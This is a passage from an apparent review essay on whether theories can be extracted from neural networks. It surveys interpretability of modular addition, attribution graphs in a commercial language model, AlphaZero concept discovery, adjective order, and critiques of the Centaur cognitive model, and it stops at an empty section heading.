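Researchers have tried to extract theories from networks in two ways. Some study a network's weights and activations until they can state what it computes. This leads first to an explanation of the network, which may or may not include a theory of its subject. Others treat an accurate network as a clean source of data about its subject and use its outputs to write a better theory of that subject, often without examining the network's internals. The resulting theory need not explain the network.

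### Adding numbers on a circle

The most complete account of how a trained network works concerns modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, and found that it used waves to do so. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too, a delayed success known as grokking.

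The method it had learned also works on an ordinary clock with 12 hours. To add 9 and 5:

1. Turn each number into an angle. An hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Represent each angle by its cosine and sine, which gives (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.866, 0.5) for 5.
2. Combine the two with the trigonometric identities taught in school:
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
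   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866
3. Give each possible answer C the score cos(A + B − C), which equals cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The highest score wins.

The values in step 2 are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle for 2 o'clock. The calculation doesn't need to subtract 12, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started. In step 3, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and the worst answer, 8, scores −1.

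The right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.134, and the network widens this lead by using several circles at once. On a second circle, where each hour is a turn of 150 degrees, the right answer again scores 1 but its neighbours score −0.866. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer 2 and its neighbours 0. The next-highest scores now belong to hours 0 and 4, which get 1 each, so the lead has grown from 0.134 to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles.

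They checked this account in several ways. A sum of five cosine terms, one for each circle, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, of which there are more than 1.4 million. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing all the other frequencies cut its loss by 70%. The explanation is therefore slightly better at addition than the full network, presumably because it leaves out remnants of memorisation and other noise.

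This is a good example of the algorithm reading. The training procedure contained no trigonometry, yet it produced a network whose trigonometric method can be described in half a page. But the result is a theory of the network, not of modular addition, which Nanda and colleagues already understood. They could recognise the waves because mathematicians had developed Fourier analysis two centuries earlier. They also note that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, on a network that solves one task with a single circuit.

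### The clock and the pizza

Similar networks may learn a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. Some were standard transformers, whose attention mechanism controls how much each input contributes and can in effect multiply two inputs. In others, they held attention constant. The identities in step 2 require multiplication, so the networks with constant attention needed another method.

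According to Zhong and colleagues, these networks average the two points instead. On the 12-hour clock, the average of (0, −1) and (−0.866, 0.5) is (−0.433, −0.25), which lies inside the circle at 210 degrees. Doubling 210 gives 420, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2. All pairs that add up to 2 have averages on the same line through the centre. The network only has to find which slice of the disc the point falls in, so Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza and the earlier one the Clock.

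The Pizza has a weakness. The numbers 9 and 3 are opposite each other on the clock, so their average is the exact centre. So is the average of 10 and 4, although the first pair adds up to 0 and the second to 2. An odd number of hours rules out exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still give weak signals. The two algorithms therefore predict different scores for an answer C, where A and B are the angles of the inputs:

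- Clock: cos(A + B − C)
- Pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

When Zhong and colleagues cut a network with constant attention down to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Using several circles compensated for the Pizza method's weakness, raising the share of correct sums from 33% with one circle to 91% with three.

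Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. But *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, so how often circles appear probably depends on the network's design and how strict the test is.

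In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and Pizza networks all follow one strategy, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one replace a sum on a 12-hour clock with sums on a 3-hour and a 4-hour clock. For example, 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 or by 4, and 2 is the only hour from 0 to 11 with both remainders. A 59-hour clock can't be split this way because 59 is prime. But a group of units can still narrow the answer to a set of candidates close together on one circle, and with enough circles only the right answer is in every set. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of circles would grow only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and found this in networks of several designs.

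Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock. They analyzed all the units that shared a frequency as a group, instead of one at a time. The values entering those units formed a filled disc, as in a Pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

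If they are right, the first reading got an intermediate step wrong but the output nearly right, because the two formulas differ only in a factor for strength. This is a real example of the identifiability problem. Everyone in the dispute agrees that these networks use waves of a few frequencies, which is enough to explain why the sums come out right. But almost three years after the first reading, they still disagreed about how the waves combine, even though the task is simple and every weight is public.

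### Tracing circuits in a commercial language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to interpret a much larger network, the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because single units in such a model are hard to interpret, they trained a substitute for some of its layers with many more units, called features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can usually label them. For one prompt at a time, the researchers drew a graph of which features had activated which others on the way to the output. They simplified the graph by hand and then tested it by changing activations in the original model.

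For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, and replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. So the model computed the state as an intermediate step rather than merely recalling a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

The result for addition was more surprising. For 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model produced the textbook explanation of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

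Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The published examples are therefore drawn from the cases that worked.

The manual step has since become easier to automate. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to sort features into groups based on their descriptions. On prompts like the one about Dallas, the model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. *ADAG* (2026) also automates the descriptions. It uses the same kind of question as a test because researchers had found very similar two-step circuits in Claude Haiku and in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with public weights.

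The 25% and 97% figures don't show progress because they measure different things. The first is the share of varied prompts for which the researchers felt they had understood something. The second comes from a single task in which everyone knew beforehand that the missing step was the name of a state. Patel and colleagues also tried a more open-ended search, which is closer to what someone looking for a latent theory would need. They annotated 1,000 graphs for continuations of Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out the ones that deserved a person's attention. They present this only as a proof of concept. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) judge in their review of the field, *Understanding Large Language Models*, that such methods are still far from explaining everything language models do.

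These are all explanations of networks. Nobody learned any geography from the Dallas circuit, and nobody expected to.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

Learning something new about a domain from a network's insides requires a network that contains knowledge people lack. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a good candidate because it learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes an earlier project in which probes decoded many existing human chess concepts from the network's activations.

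Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and comparing them. The researchers took positions in which it clearly preferred one continuation to another and recorded the network's activations along both. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

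v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation, z⁻ for those along the rejected one, and the dot for a weighted sum. Such a v measures something that the preferred line has more of. Nobody has to specify in advance what it is.

Schut and colleagues discarded most of these candidates. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system improve at similar positions, and if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. In the 2023 preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the first test removed 97.6% of the concepts and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

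Four top grandmasters, among them current and former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. They solved positions that involved a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then solved new ones. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often after this training than before. In one position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at an exposed black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

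This is knowledge of chess that came from inside the network, but it is hard to call it a theory. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them, and they roughly describe the one above as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The players learned from examples, as the network had, and may now have the idea without being able to state it. If so, the idea is no more readable in their minds than it was in the network.

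The evidence is also limited because only four players took part, and it is hard to tell whether they learned a particular concept or got used to AlphaZero's style. A concept counted as new if it was missing from a sample of human games, which does not establish that no player knew it. The result still matters to the dispute about latent theories because the search did not start from a human concept. It shows that people can get something useful out of a network without a theory to guide the search, although in this case they did not get a statement.

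### Do language models hide a theory of adjective order?

English speakers say "a large wooden box" and seldom "a wooden large box". Linguists have tried to explain such preferences since the nineteenth century, but the best combination of their explanations accounts for only 71% of the orders people use. In *Black Big Boxes*, Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models "hide" a better theory. Their question is about the inside of the models, but they answered it using the models' predictions and training text.

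They collected 2,678 phrases with two adjectives from books, Wikipedia and transcribed conversations, and swapped the adjectives in each. Then they checked whether Pythia models gave the original order a higher probability. For comparison, they tested three explanations from the literature: shorter adjectives come first, adjectives closely associated with the noun stay near it, and more subjective adjectives come first, as in "a beautiful wooden box".

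| Predictor | Original order preferred |
|---|---|
| Largest Pythia model, with the rest of the sentence | 94.1% |
| Largest Pythia model, phrase alone | 91.6% |
| How often each order of the two adjectives occurs in the training text | 90.3% |
| Subjectivity (on the 1,005 phrases with ratings) | 69.3% |
| Association with the noun | 62.4% |
| Length | 49.6% |

The gap between 94.1% and 69.3% may reflect word-pair frequencies rather than a hidden theory. As the third row indicates, someone who only counted how often "large wooden" and "wooden large" occur in the training text would do almost as well as the model. These counts aren't a theory of adjective order, because they are what such a theory would have to explain.

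At least one of the three linguistic explanations picks the right order for 93.1% of the phrases that have subjectivity ratings. Tossing three coins for each phrase would do nearly as well, since at least one coin would pick the right order 87.5% of the time, but it would give no way to tell which coin was right.

To find out whether the models do more than count, Jumelet and colleagues needed pairs of adjectives that a model had never seen. The full training text was so large that only four of the 2,678 pairs were missing from it, so they took saved copies of the models from early in training and tested each on pairs it had not yet seen. At best, the models were right about 85% of the time, far above chance. The models had learned something general about which adjectives come first, though the researchers describe the generalisation as limited.

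The models' preferences also depended on the rest of the sentence. The real context strengthened the preference for the original order in 65.1% of cases, compared with 39.6% for random contexts. A few hand-made examples suggest why. After a question about someone's favourite colour of house, a model preferred "red small houses" to the usual "small red houses". It also preferred an unusual order when a parallel phrase earlier in the sentence was also in an unusual order.

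These two patterns are the closest thing here to an extracted theory. They are about English, are simple enough to state in a sentence, and involve context, which most theories of adjective order ignore. But linguists had known since the 1960s that emphasis can reverse the usual order, and a handful of examples is not enough to establish a rule. Researchers could infer from the high score that their theories were missing something, but not what it was. Jumelet and colleagues propose removing every phrase with two adjectives from the training text and retraining the model. If the preferences survived, they would have to come from something more abstract than counts.

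### Using accuracy to find what a theory misses

Psychologists who study choice have developed a more systematic way to use such a gap. In a large dataset, many of a theory's worst errors are due to chance, so looking at them is not a reliable way to improve the theory. If 10 people judge a dilemma on which the population is evenly split, it is not unusual for 7 of them to choose the same side. A theory that correctly predicted an even split would then seem to be off by 20 percentage points.

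Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed a remedy in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020). They train a neural network on the whole dataset. Because the network combines information from many similar cases, its predictions contain much less of this noise than the raw choices do. They then compare the written theory with the network instead of with the data:

regret = (network's prediction − theory's prediction)²

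A large regret marks a predictable case that the theory got wrong. A person looks for what those cases have in common, adds it to the theory and repeats the comparison.

The researchers tried this on part of the Moral Machine dataset, in which people from around the world made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The starting theory gave each character a value and added the values up. Comparing this theory with the network led them to add principles about who should be saved, based on characteristics such as age and sex. The comparison also suggested three more specific effects, which they confirmed independently. For example, people's strong preference for saving humans over animals weakens when the human is a criminal, and people hold children less responsible than adults for crossing the road illegally.

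These are statements about human moral judgement that anyone can read. People used the network to find where to look, but they supplied the hypotheses themselves and did not need to know how the network made its predictions. The same method works with any sufficiently accurate predictor, including Centaur, a language model trained on choices from many psychology experiments.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, made the network itself resemble a theory. They collected choices between gambles in almost 10,000 problems. Classical theories of such choices assign a gamble the value

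V = Σ π(pᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a possible prize, pᵢ is its probability, u measures how much people value the prize and π how much weight they give to the probability. The shape of u matters. Take a sure 4 dollars and an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing, and let π leave probabilities as they are. If u(x) = x, the gamble is worth 5 and the sure thing 4, so people should gamble. If u(x) is the square root of x, the gamble is worth 1.58 and the sure thing 2, so they should not.

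Psychologists usually choose the shapes of u and π themselves. Peterson and colleagues kept the formula and let a neural network learn the shapes from data. The network learned curves much like those in prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risky choice. The researchers then dropped the formula's assumptions one at a time and measured how much the predictions improved. One assumption that had hurt the predictions was that people value each gamble without regard to the other one on offer.

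An unrestricted network predicted best, but nobody could interpret it. The researchers therefore wrote a new theory in which people combine two versions of the utility function u and two versions of the probability weighting function π, in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles. This theory was nearly as accurate as the unrestricted network. It is the clearest case so far in which work with networks produced an interpretable domain theory that was better than the existing ones.

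Its scope is less certain. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Thomas and colleagues compared several models on this dataset and on choices from a laboratory. Online participants were closer to indifferent than laboratory participants, even when one gamble was plainly better, which suggests that their decisions were noisier. Some of what a network learns from such data may therefore be about online experiments, much as the skin-cancer classifiers learned about rulers. An accurate network makes it easier to find patterns in a dataset that a theory misses, but not to tell whether they belong in the theory.

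### Networks small enough to draw

The two routes can be combined if the network that predicts people's choices is small enough to interpret. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained networks with one to four units to predict the choices of individual humans and animals in six learning tasks. In a typical task, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options, and the chance of a reward from each changes over time. The tiny networks often predicted choices better than classical models, and about as well as much larger networks.

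A network with one unit carries a single number from one choice to the next. One can draw everything it does by plotting how much that number changes against its current value, with a separate curve for each outcome. Consider a classical model in which x is the animal's preference for the left option. After a reward on the left, the model updates x by the rule

x ← x + 0.3 × (1 − x)

If x is 0, it rises by 0.3, but if x is 0.5, it rises by only 0.15. On the plot, this rule is a straight line that slopes down to zero at x = 1, and its steepness is the learning rate. If the curve for a trained network bends, the learning rate depends on how strong the animal's preference already is. Ji-An and colleagues found such variable learning rates, which the simplest classical models do not have.

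The plot explains the network completely. Because the network was trained on one animal's choices, the plot is also a hypothesis about that animal, though another mechanism could produce the same choices. A network of four units has only 16 subsets of units, so the intractability results don't matter here. The number of units also suggests how many quantities one has to track to predict the behaviour.

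This works because the behaviour is simple. A few numbers are enough to summarise an animal's recent experience with two options. They would not be enough to summarise the first half of an English sentence, and a diagram with hundreds of dimensions would be no easier to read than the network's weights.

### Searching for programs directly

Another option is to skip the network and have a computer search for the readable theory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recounts the history of BACON, a program that Langley, Bradshaw, Żytkow and Simon described in 1987. BACON looked for equations by forming ratios and products of measured quantities until one of them stayed constant. For the planets, the square of the orbital period divided by the cube of the distance from the Sun is constant, which is Kepler's third law. With periods in years and distances in multiples of Earth's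 distance from the Sun, Mars gives 1.881² / 1.524³ and Jupiter 11.86² / 5.203³, both almost exactly 1. BACON rediscovered known laws from tidy data, and people had chosen which quantities to measure.

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro et al., 2025) uses a language model to write short computer programs that might predict an individual's next choice in a reward-learning task. The system adjusts each program's numerical settings to fit the data and scores its predictions. It then shows the best programs to the language model, which writes new variations to be fitted and scored in turn. The resulting programs predicted the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies better than the best models scientists had written for each species.

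A program of this kind is already in a form that people can read, criticise and change. Reading it still takes work, because a search that rewards prediction does little to discourage lines that add complexity for a small gain. The language model's training text also presumably included much of what psychologists have written about learning from rewards, so the search may be recombining their theories. The programs would be just as useful, but the new theory would have come partly from old ones and only partly from the data.

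### What each extraction needed

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers combine Marr's levels of analysis. They observe that interpretability work has concentrated on implementation, with less on algorithms and little on what a system computes and why. Examining a network's internals can show how it reaches an answer, but researchers must already understand the question it is answering. Using the network's predictions instead can improve an account of what people choose without explaining how either the network or the person makes the choice.

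| Study | What the researchers examined | What they needed beforehand | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | A one-layer network that adds | The right answers and Fourier analysis | A formula for the network |
| Lindsey and colleagues | A commercial language model, one prompt at a time | A good idea of the likely steps | Partial circuits in the network |
| Schut and colleagues | A superhuman chess program | No list of concepts, but expert pupils | Chess knowledge, mostly unstated |
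| Jumelet and colleagues | Outputs of models with up to 12 billion weights | Existing theories and the training text | Two suggestions about English |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Predictions of moral judgements | A theory to improve | New principles and effects |
| Peterson and colleagues | Predictions of choices between gambles | The general form of older theories | A readable theory of choice |
| Ji-An and colleagues | Networks of one to four units | Classical models for comparison | Diagrams of individual strategies |
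| Castro and colleagues | Programs, with no trained network to read | A language model that has probably read the field | Short predictive programs |

Extraction worked best on small or simple networks. The complete explanations are all of networks that do one task and have either a few units or a very regular structure. In the commercial language model, researchers could explain only parts of the computation, and only for some prompts. AlphaZero is the main exception, since it is a large network and chess is a hard game, but the researchers gave up on stating what they had found.

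Prior theory also mattered, which partly supports Kodner and colleagues' claim that one needs a theory to recognise a theory. The most readable results came from researchers who started with a good theory and changed it. The search for concepts in AlphaZero assumed the least and produced the concepts that are hardest to put into words. But researchers who started with a theory still found something new. Agrawal and colleagues' initial model did not include the effect of age on blame, and prospect theory did not include the mixture of value functions.

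It is less clear that these new theories were ever inside a network. Agrawal and colleagues used the network as a substitute for data they did not have. With enough people judging every dilemma, they could have compared their theory with the raw choices and found the same effects. Castro and colleagues matched programs to behaviour directly. These studies recovered a pattern in human choices, which a network had helped to reveal. That may be all a psychologist wants, but it gives little support to the stronger idea that a network already contains the theory and people only have to extract it.

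Nobody has yet done for language, the subject that started the dispute, what Peterson and colleagues did for gambles. One obstacle is that their method subtracts a written theory's predictions from the network's, so the theory must assign a number to every case. Subjectivity ratings covered only 1,005 of the 2,678 adjective phrases, and most grammars classify sentences as good or bad without predicting how strongly people will prefer one to another.

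## From an explanation of the network to a theory of the human mind

Getting from an explanation of a network to a theory of the human mind takes an extra premise, that people produce the behaviour in the same way. Researchers have almost completely explained how a small transformer uses cosines and sines to add on a clock face, but even a complete explanation would give them no reason to think that people add this way. The inference is more tempting when a network has learned from human text or human choices, because it then behaves much as people do, but it still needs the extra premise. Researchers usually defend this premise by showing how closely the network matches people.

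### What a match with people implies

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine this defence with formal logic. Let P stand for "the model's outputs or activations correlate with data from people" and Q for "the model does what people do", by the same mechanism. The argument then goes:

1. If Q, then P.
2. P.
3. Therefore, Q.

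Line 1 is reasonable, since a model that worked as people do would produce similar data. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. An example is "if it has rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; therefore, it has rained". The street could also be wet because a pipe burst.

The argument would be valid if line 1 were "if P, then Q". Much of the work comparing networks with brains reads as if researchers accepted that conditional, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone really does. They mention that engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice no change, yet a network then classifies it as a gibbon. The network's answers still correlate with people's on ordinary photographs, so P is true and Q is false. Researchers who meet such cases usually say the network needs better training or a better design.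 They don't conclude that the correlation was never there, as "if P, then Q" would require.

The conditional fails because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which is known as multiple realizability. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Someone who opened the clockwork one and inferred that the other also needs winding would be wrong.

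But both clocks have a part that repeats at a steady rate, such as a pendulum or a quartz crystal, because any accurate clock needs one. Someone who understood the clockwork clock could guess that the other had such a part, though not what it was made of. An explanation of a network might carry over to people in the same limited way. If every workable method of choosing verbs requires keeping track of the subject, people must keep track of it too, whatever their neurons are doing. The contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, is one reason to hope that explanations will carry over like this.

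### When a match is evidence

Guest and Martin still see value in correlations, but they want researchers to propose a mechanism first and then use correlations to test it. They also note that inference to the best explanation, which scientists use all the time, has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. It can be good reasoning, but only if there are good explanations to choose from.

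How much a match supports Q depends on how likely the match would have been anyway. Bayes's theorem makes this exact:

odds of Q after the match = odds of Q before × Pr(P | Q) / Pr(P | not Q)

Suppose a scientist initially gives Q a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9), and a model with the human mechanism would certainly match. If only 5% of models with other mechanisms would match, the odds rise by a factor of 20 and the probability of Q becomes 69%. If 80% of them would match, the odds rise by a factor of 1.25 and the probability becomes only about 12%.

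How informative a match is depends on what engineers trained the network to do. A network trained on people's answers will probably match more answers of the same kind, whatever its mechanism. A match that nobody trained for is more informative, as when networks trained only to label photographs predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys.

### How Centaur performed

Centaur, the model of human choices mentioned earlier, is the best-known model deliberately trained to match people. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. The researchers had rewritten each experiment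 as text by hand. In one, the text describes two slot machines, B and C, and then records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and so on. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and added about 100 million new ones, which they trained to predict what participants did, not the rest of the text.

Centaur was compared with plain Llama and 14 existing cognitive and statistical models on data from the tenth of participants kept back for testing. The table shows the average negative log probability each model gave to the choices people actually made, so lower is better.

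| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the cognitive models. It outperformed them in all but one experiment. The other rows test Centaur on tasks that are not in Psych-101. In the second row, magic carpets replaced the spaceships in the training data. The training data also included games with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three, and it contained no logical reasoning tasks.

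The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, because Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur's input included each person's earlier choices. Psychologists normally fit such models to one participant at a time, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025).

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some of the games by itself. In the "horizon task", which measures how people balance trying unfamiliar options against choosing good ones, it earned an average reward of 54.1, while people earned 52.8. In another study, participants had found it hard to predict the moves of an artificial player whose statistics matched those of human players. Centaur had the same difficulty, correctly predicting 64% of the human moves but only 35% of the artificial ones.

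### The comparison with brain activity

Centaur was not trained on brain data, so a match with the brain could be stronger evidence. Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the carpet game or an abstract version of it. For each person and brain region, they fitted a weighted sum of Centaur's activations to predict the region's activity, then tested it on scans they had not used for fitting. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer they examined, and much better than the variables of a conventional cognitive model.

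This is harder to interpret than it looks. The predictions were best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants had pressed the buttons with their right hands. The researchers suggest that Centaur may do well there because it is good at predicting which button people will press. A network could predict the button without sharing any of the steps people use to decide. When people read sentences in the scanner instead, Centaur's correlation, averaged across layers, was only 0.007 higher than Llama's.

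### How Centaur helped to produce a strategy

Binz and colleagues use an older experiment to illustrate how a model like Centaur could lead to a readable theory. In the experiment, four experts had each approved or rejected two products, and participants had to decide which product was better. The participants knew that the experts were 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% reliable.

Psychologists already had three strategies for such choices. Each scores a product by adding up the weights of the experts who approved it.

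| Strategy | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-additive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Equal weighting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take-the-best | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In take-the-best, each weight is larger than all the later ones together, so the most reliable expert who prefers one product settles the matter. The researchers then went through these steps:

1. They gave participants' choices to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, and asked it to explain them. It gave several explanations, and one caught their attention: people choose the product with more approvals and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.
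2. They turned this into a formula. It fitted better than the three older strategies, with a score of 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures misfit and adds a penalty for adjustable parameters. Centaur's score was 72.5, so there was still a lot to explain.
3. They looked at the ten responses on which Centaur's predictions beat the formula's by the most. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer approvals but a more reliable expert on its side.
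4. They inferred that people do not switch between the two rules so strictly, and replaced the either-or rule with an average of the two:

w = σ · w(take-the-best) + (1 − σ) · w(equal weighting)

Here w stands for the weights, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 fitted to each participant. The AIC fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

In one of the awkward cases, experts 1 and 4 approved product A, experts 2, 3 and 4 approved product B, and the participant chose A. The rule from step 1 picks B, which has three approvals to A's two. With σ at 0.9, the average is about 1.21 for A and about 1.09 for B, so it picks A, as the participant did.

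### Where the strategy came from

Nobody looked inside Centaur. The two rules came from the psychological literature, and DeepSeek-R1, which was presumably trained on some of that literature, suggested combining them. The researchers chose that suggestion from several, noticed what the ten cases had in common and decided to take an average. Centaur showed which responses were predictable, as a network does whenever researchers compare its predictions with a theory's errors. This helped because the experiment had fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a network specifically for it.

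The new strategy is still a weighted sum, with steeper weights than the original weighted-additive strategy and an extra parameter, because the average of two sets of weights is another set of weights. If σ is 0.9, the averaged weights are 1, 0.55, 0.325 and about 0.21. A person who mixes the two rules in this way will choose exactly like a person who trusts the four experts in those proportions and has never used either rule. Multiple realizability is therefore a problem even for a one-line theory, since choices alone can't show whether people combine rules, as Binz and colleagues conclude, or follow a weighted-additive strategy with steeper weights.

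Testing the formula on new people would also be worthwhile, because the researchers seem to have scored it on the same participants whose choices suggested it.

Some of Centaur's developers have since automated the procedure. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Qwen3 the program for one of the three old strategies, together with the responses that Centaur had predicted noticeably better than the program did. Qwen3 rewrote the program, and they repeated this five times. The resulting programs had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best had 71.7. Several of them gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which lets a program behave like take-the-best, weighted adding, or something in between. The paper cites a 2018 article by Parpart, Jones and Love for that idea.

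People supplied the starting strategies and wrote instructions to Qwen3 that listed the experts' reliabilities in order, although Binz, Rmus and colleagues describe the process as discovery without human input. One could test what Centaur added by repeating the procedure with the strategy's worst errors on the raw data instead of the errors Centaur picked out. If the resulting programs were equally good, Centaur would have contributed very little to the theory.

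### Memory for 256 digits

Critics have mostly attacked the larger claim that Centaur is a model of cognition. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news story reposted by the site Kritik Bakis, describes two tests by Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. In a test of reaction time, Bowers could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, faster than any person could.

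The memory result is more damaging. Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, and Centaur predicts participants' answers on it better than the cognitive model does. It apparently learned to predict responses to the lists that experimenters had used, without learning the limit that a theory of memory is supposed to explain. The reaction-time result is harder to judge, because Centaur processes only text. Binz and colleagues found that people tend to respond more slowly where Centaur's predictions are less certain, so its outputs carry information about timing, but it has no process that takes as long as people take and for the same reasons.

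Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, make three objections. They argue that nobody has put Centaur through severe tests, that it lacks even the most basic limits of the human mind, and that even if it behaved like a person under odd conditions, it would be unclear what anyone had learned. Better data could help with the first two. If someone added experiments with very long lists of digits to Psych-101, Centaur would probably stop recalling 256 of them. But psychologists would still not know why people stop at seven, so the third objection would remain.

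### Removing the task

Other critics have asked what information Centaur uses. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the model's input in three ways on the four tasks where it does best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the participant's past choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J".

Centaur did worse after every change, but it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the false ones. When given only past choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

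The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the text still contained a record of someone who had ignored the order for many rounds, and a good predictor would expect that person to keep ignoring it. When the instructions were removed, the record still mentioned trees, gardens and points, which were enough to guess much about the task. The results from past choices alone are harder to explain away, because Centaur then had no information about the task.

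Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, similarly found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, and that it does worse than the cognitive models on some tasks when the choice history is removed. These patterns are real facts about behaviour, since people do have habits such as pressing the same button again, but an experimenter who asks how people learn from rewards isn't asking about those habits.

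The *Nature* paper already contained a hint of this. In two large experiments, Centaur predicted choices better than any model that considers each question separately should be able to. When the researchers made Centaur consider each question separately, it only matched the cognitive models. That is still an achievement for a single model that nobody designed for either task, but the main results suggest a much larger lead.

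### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

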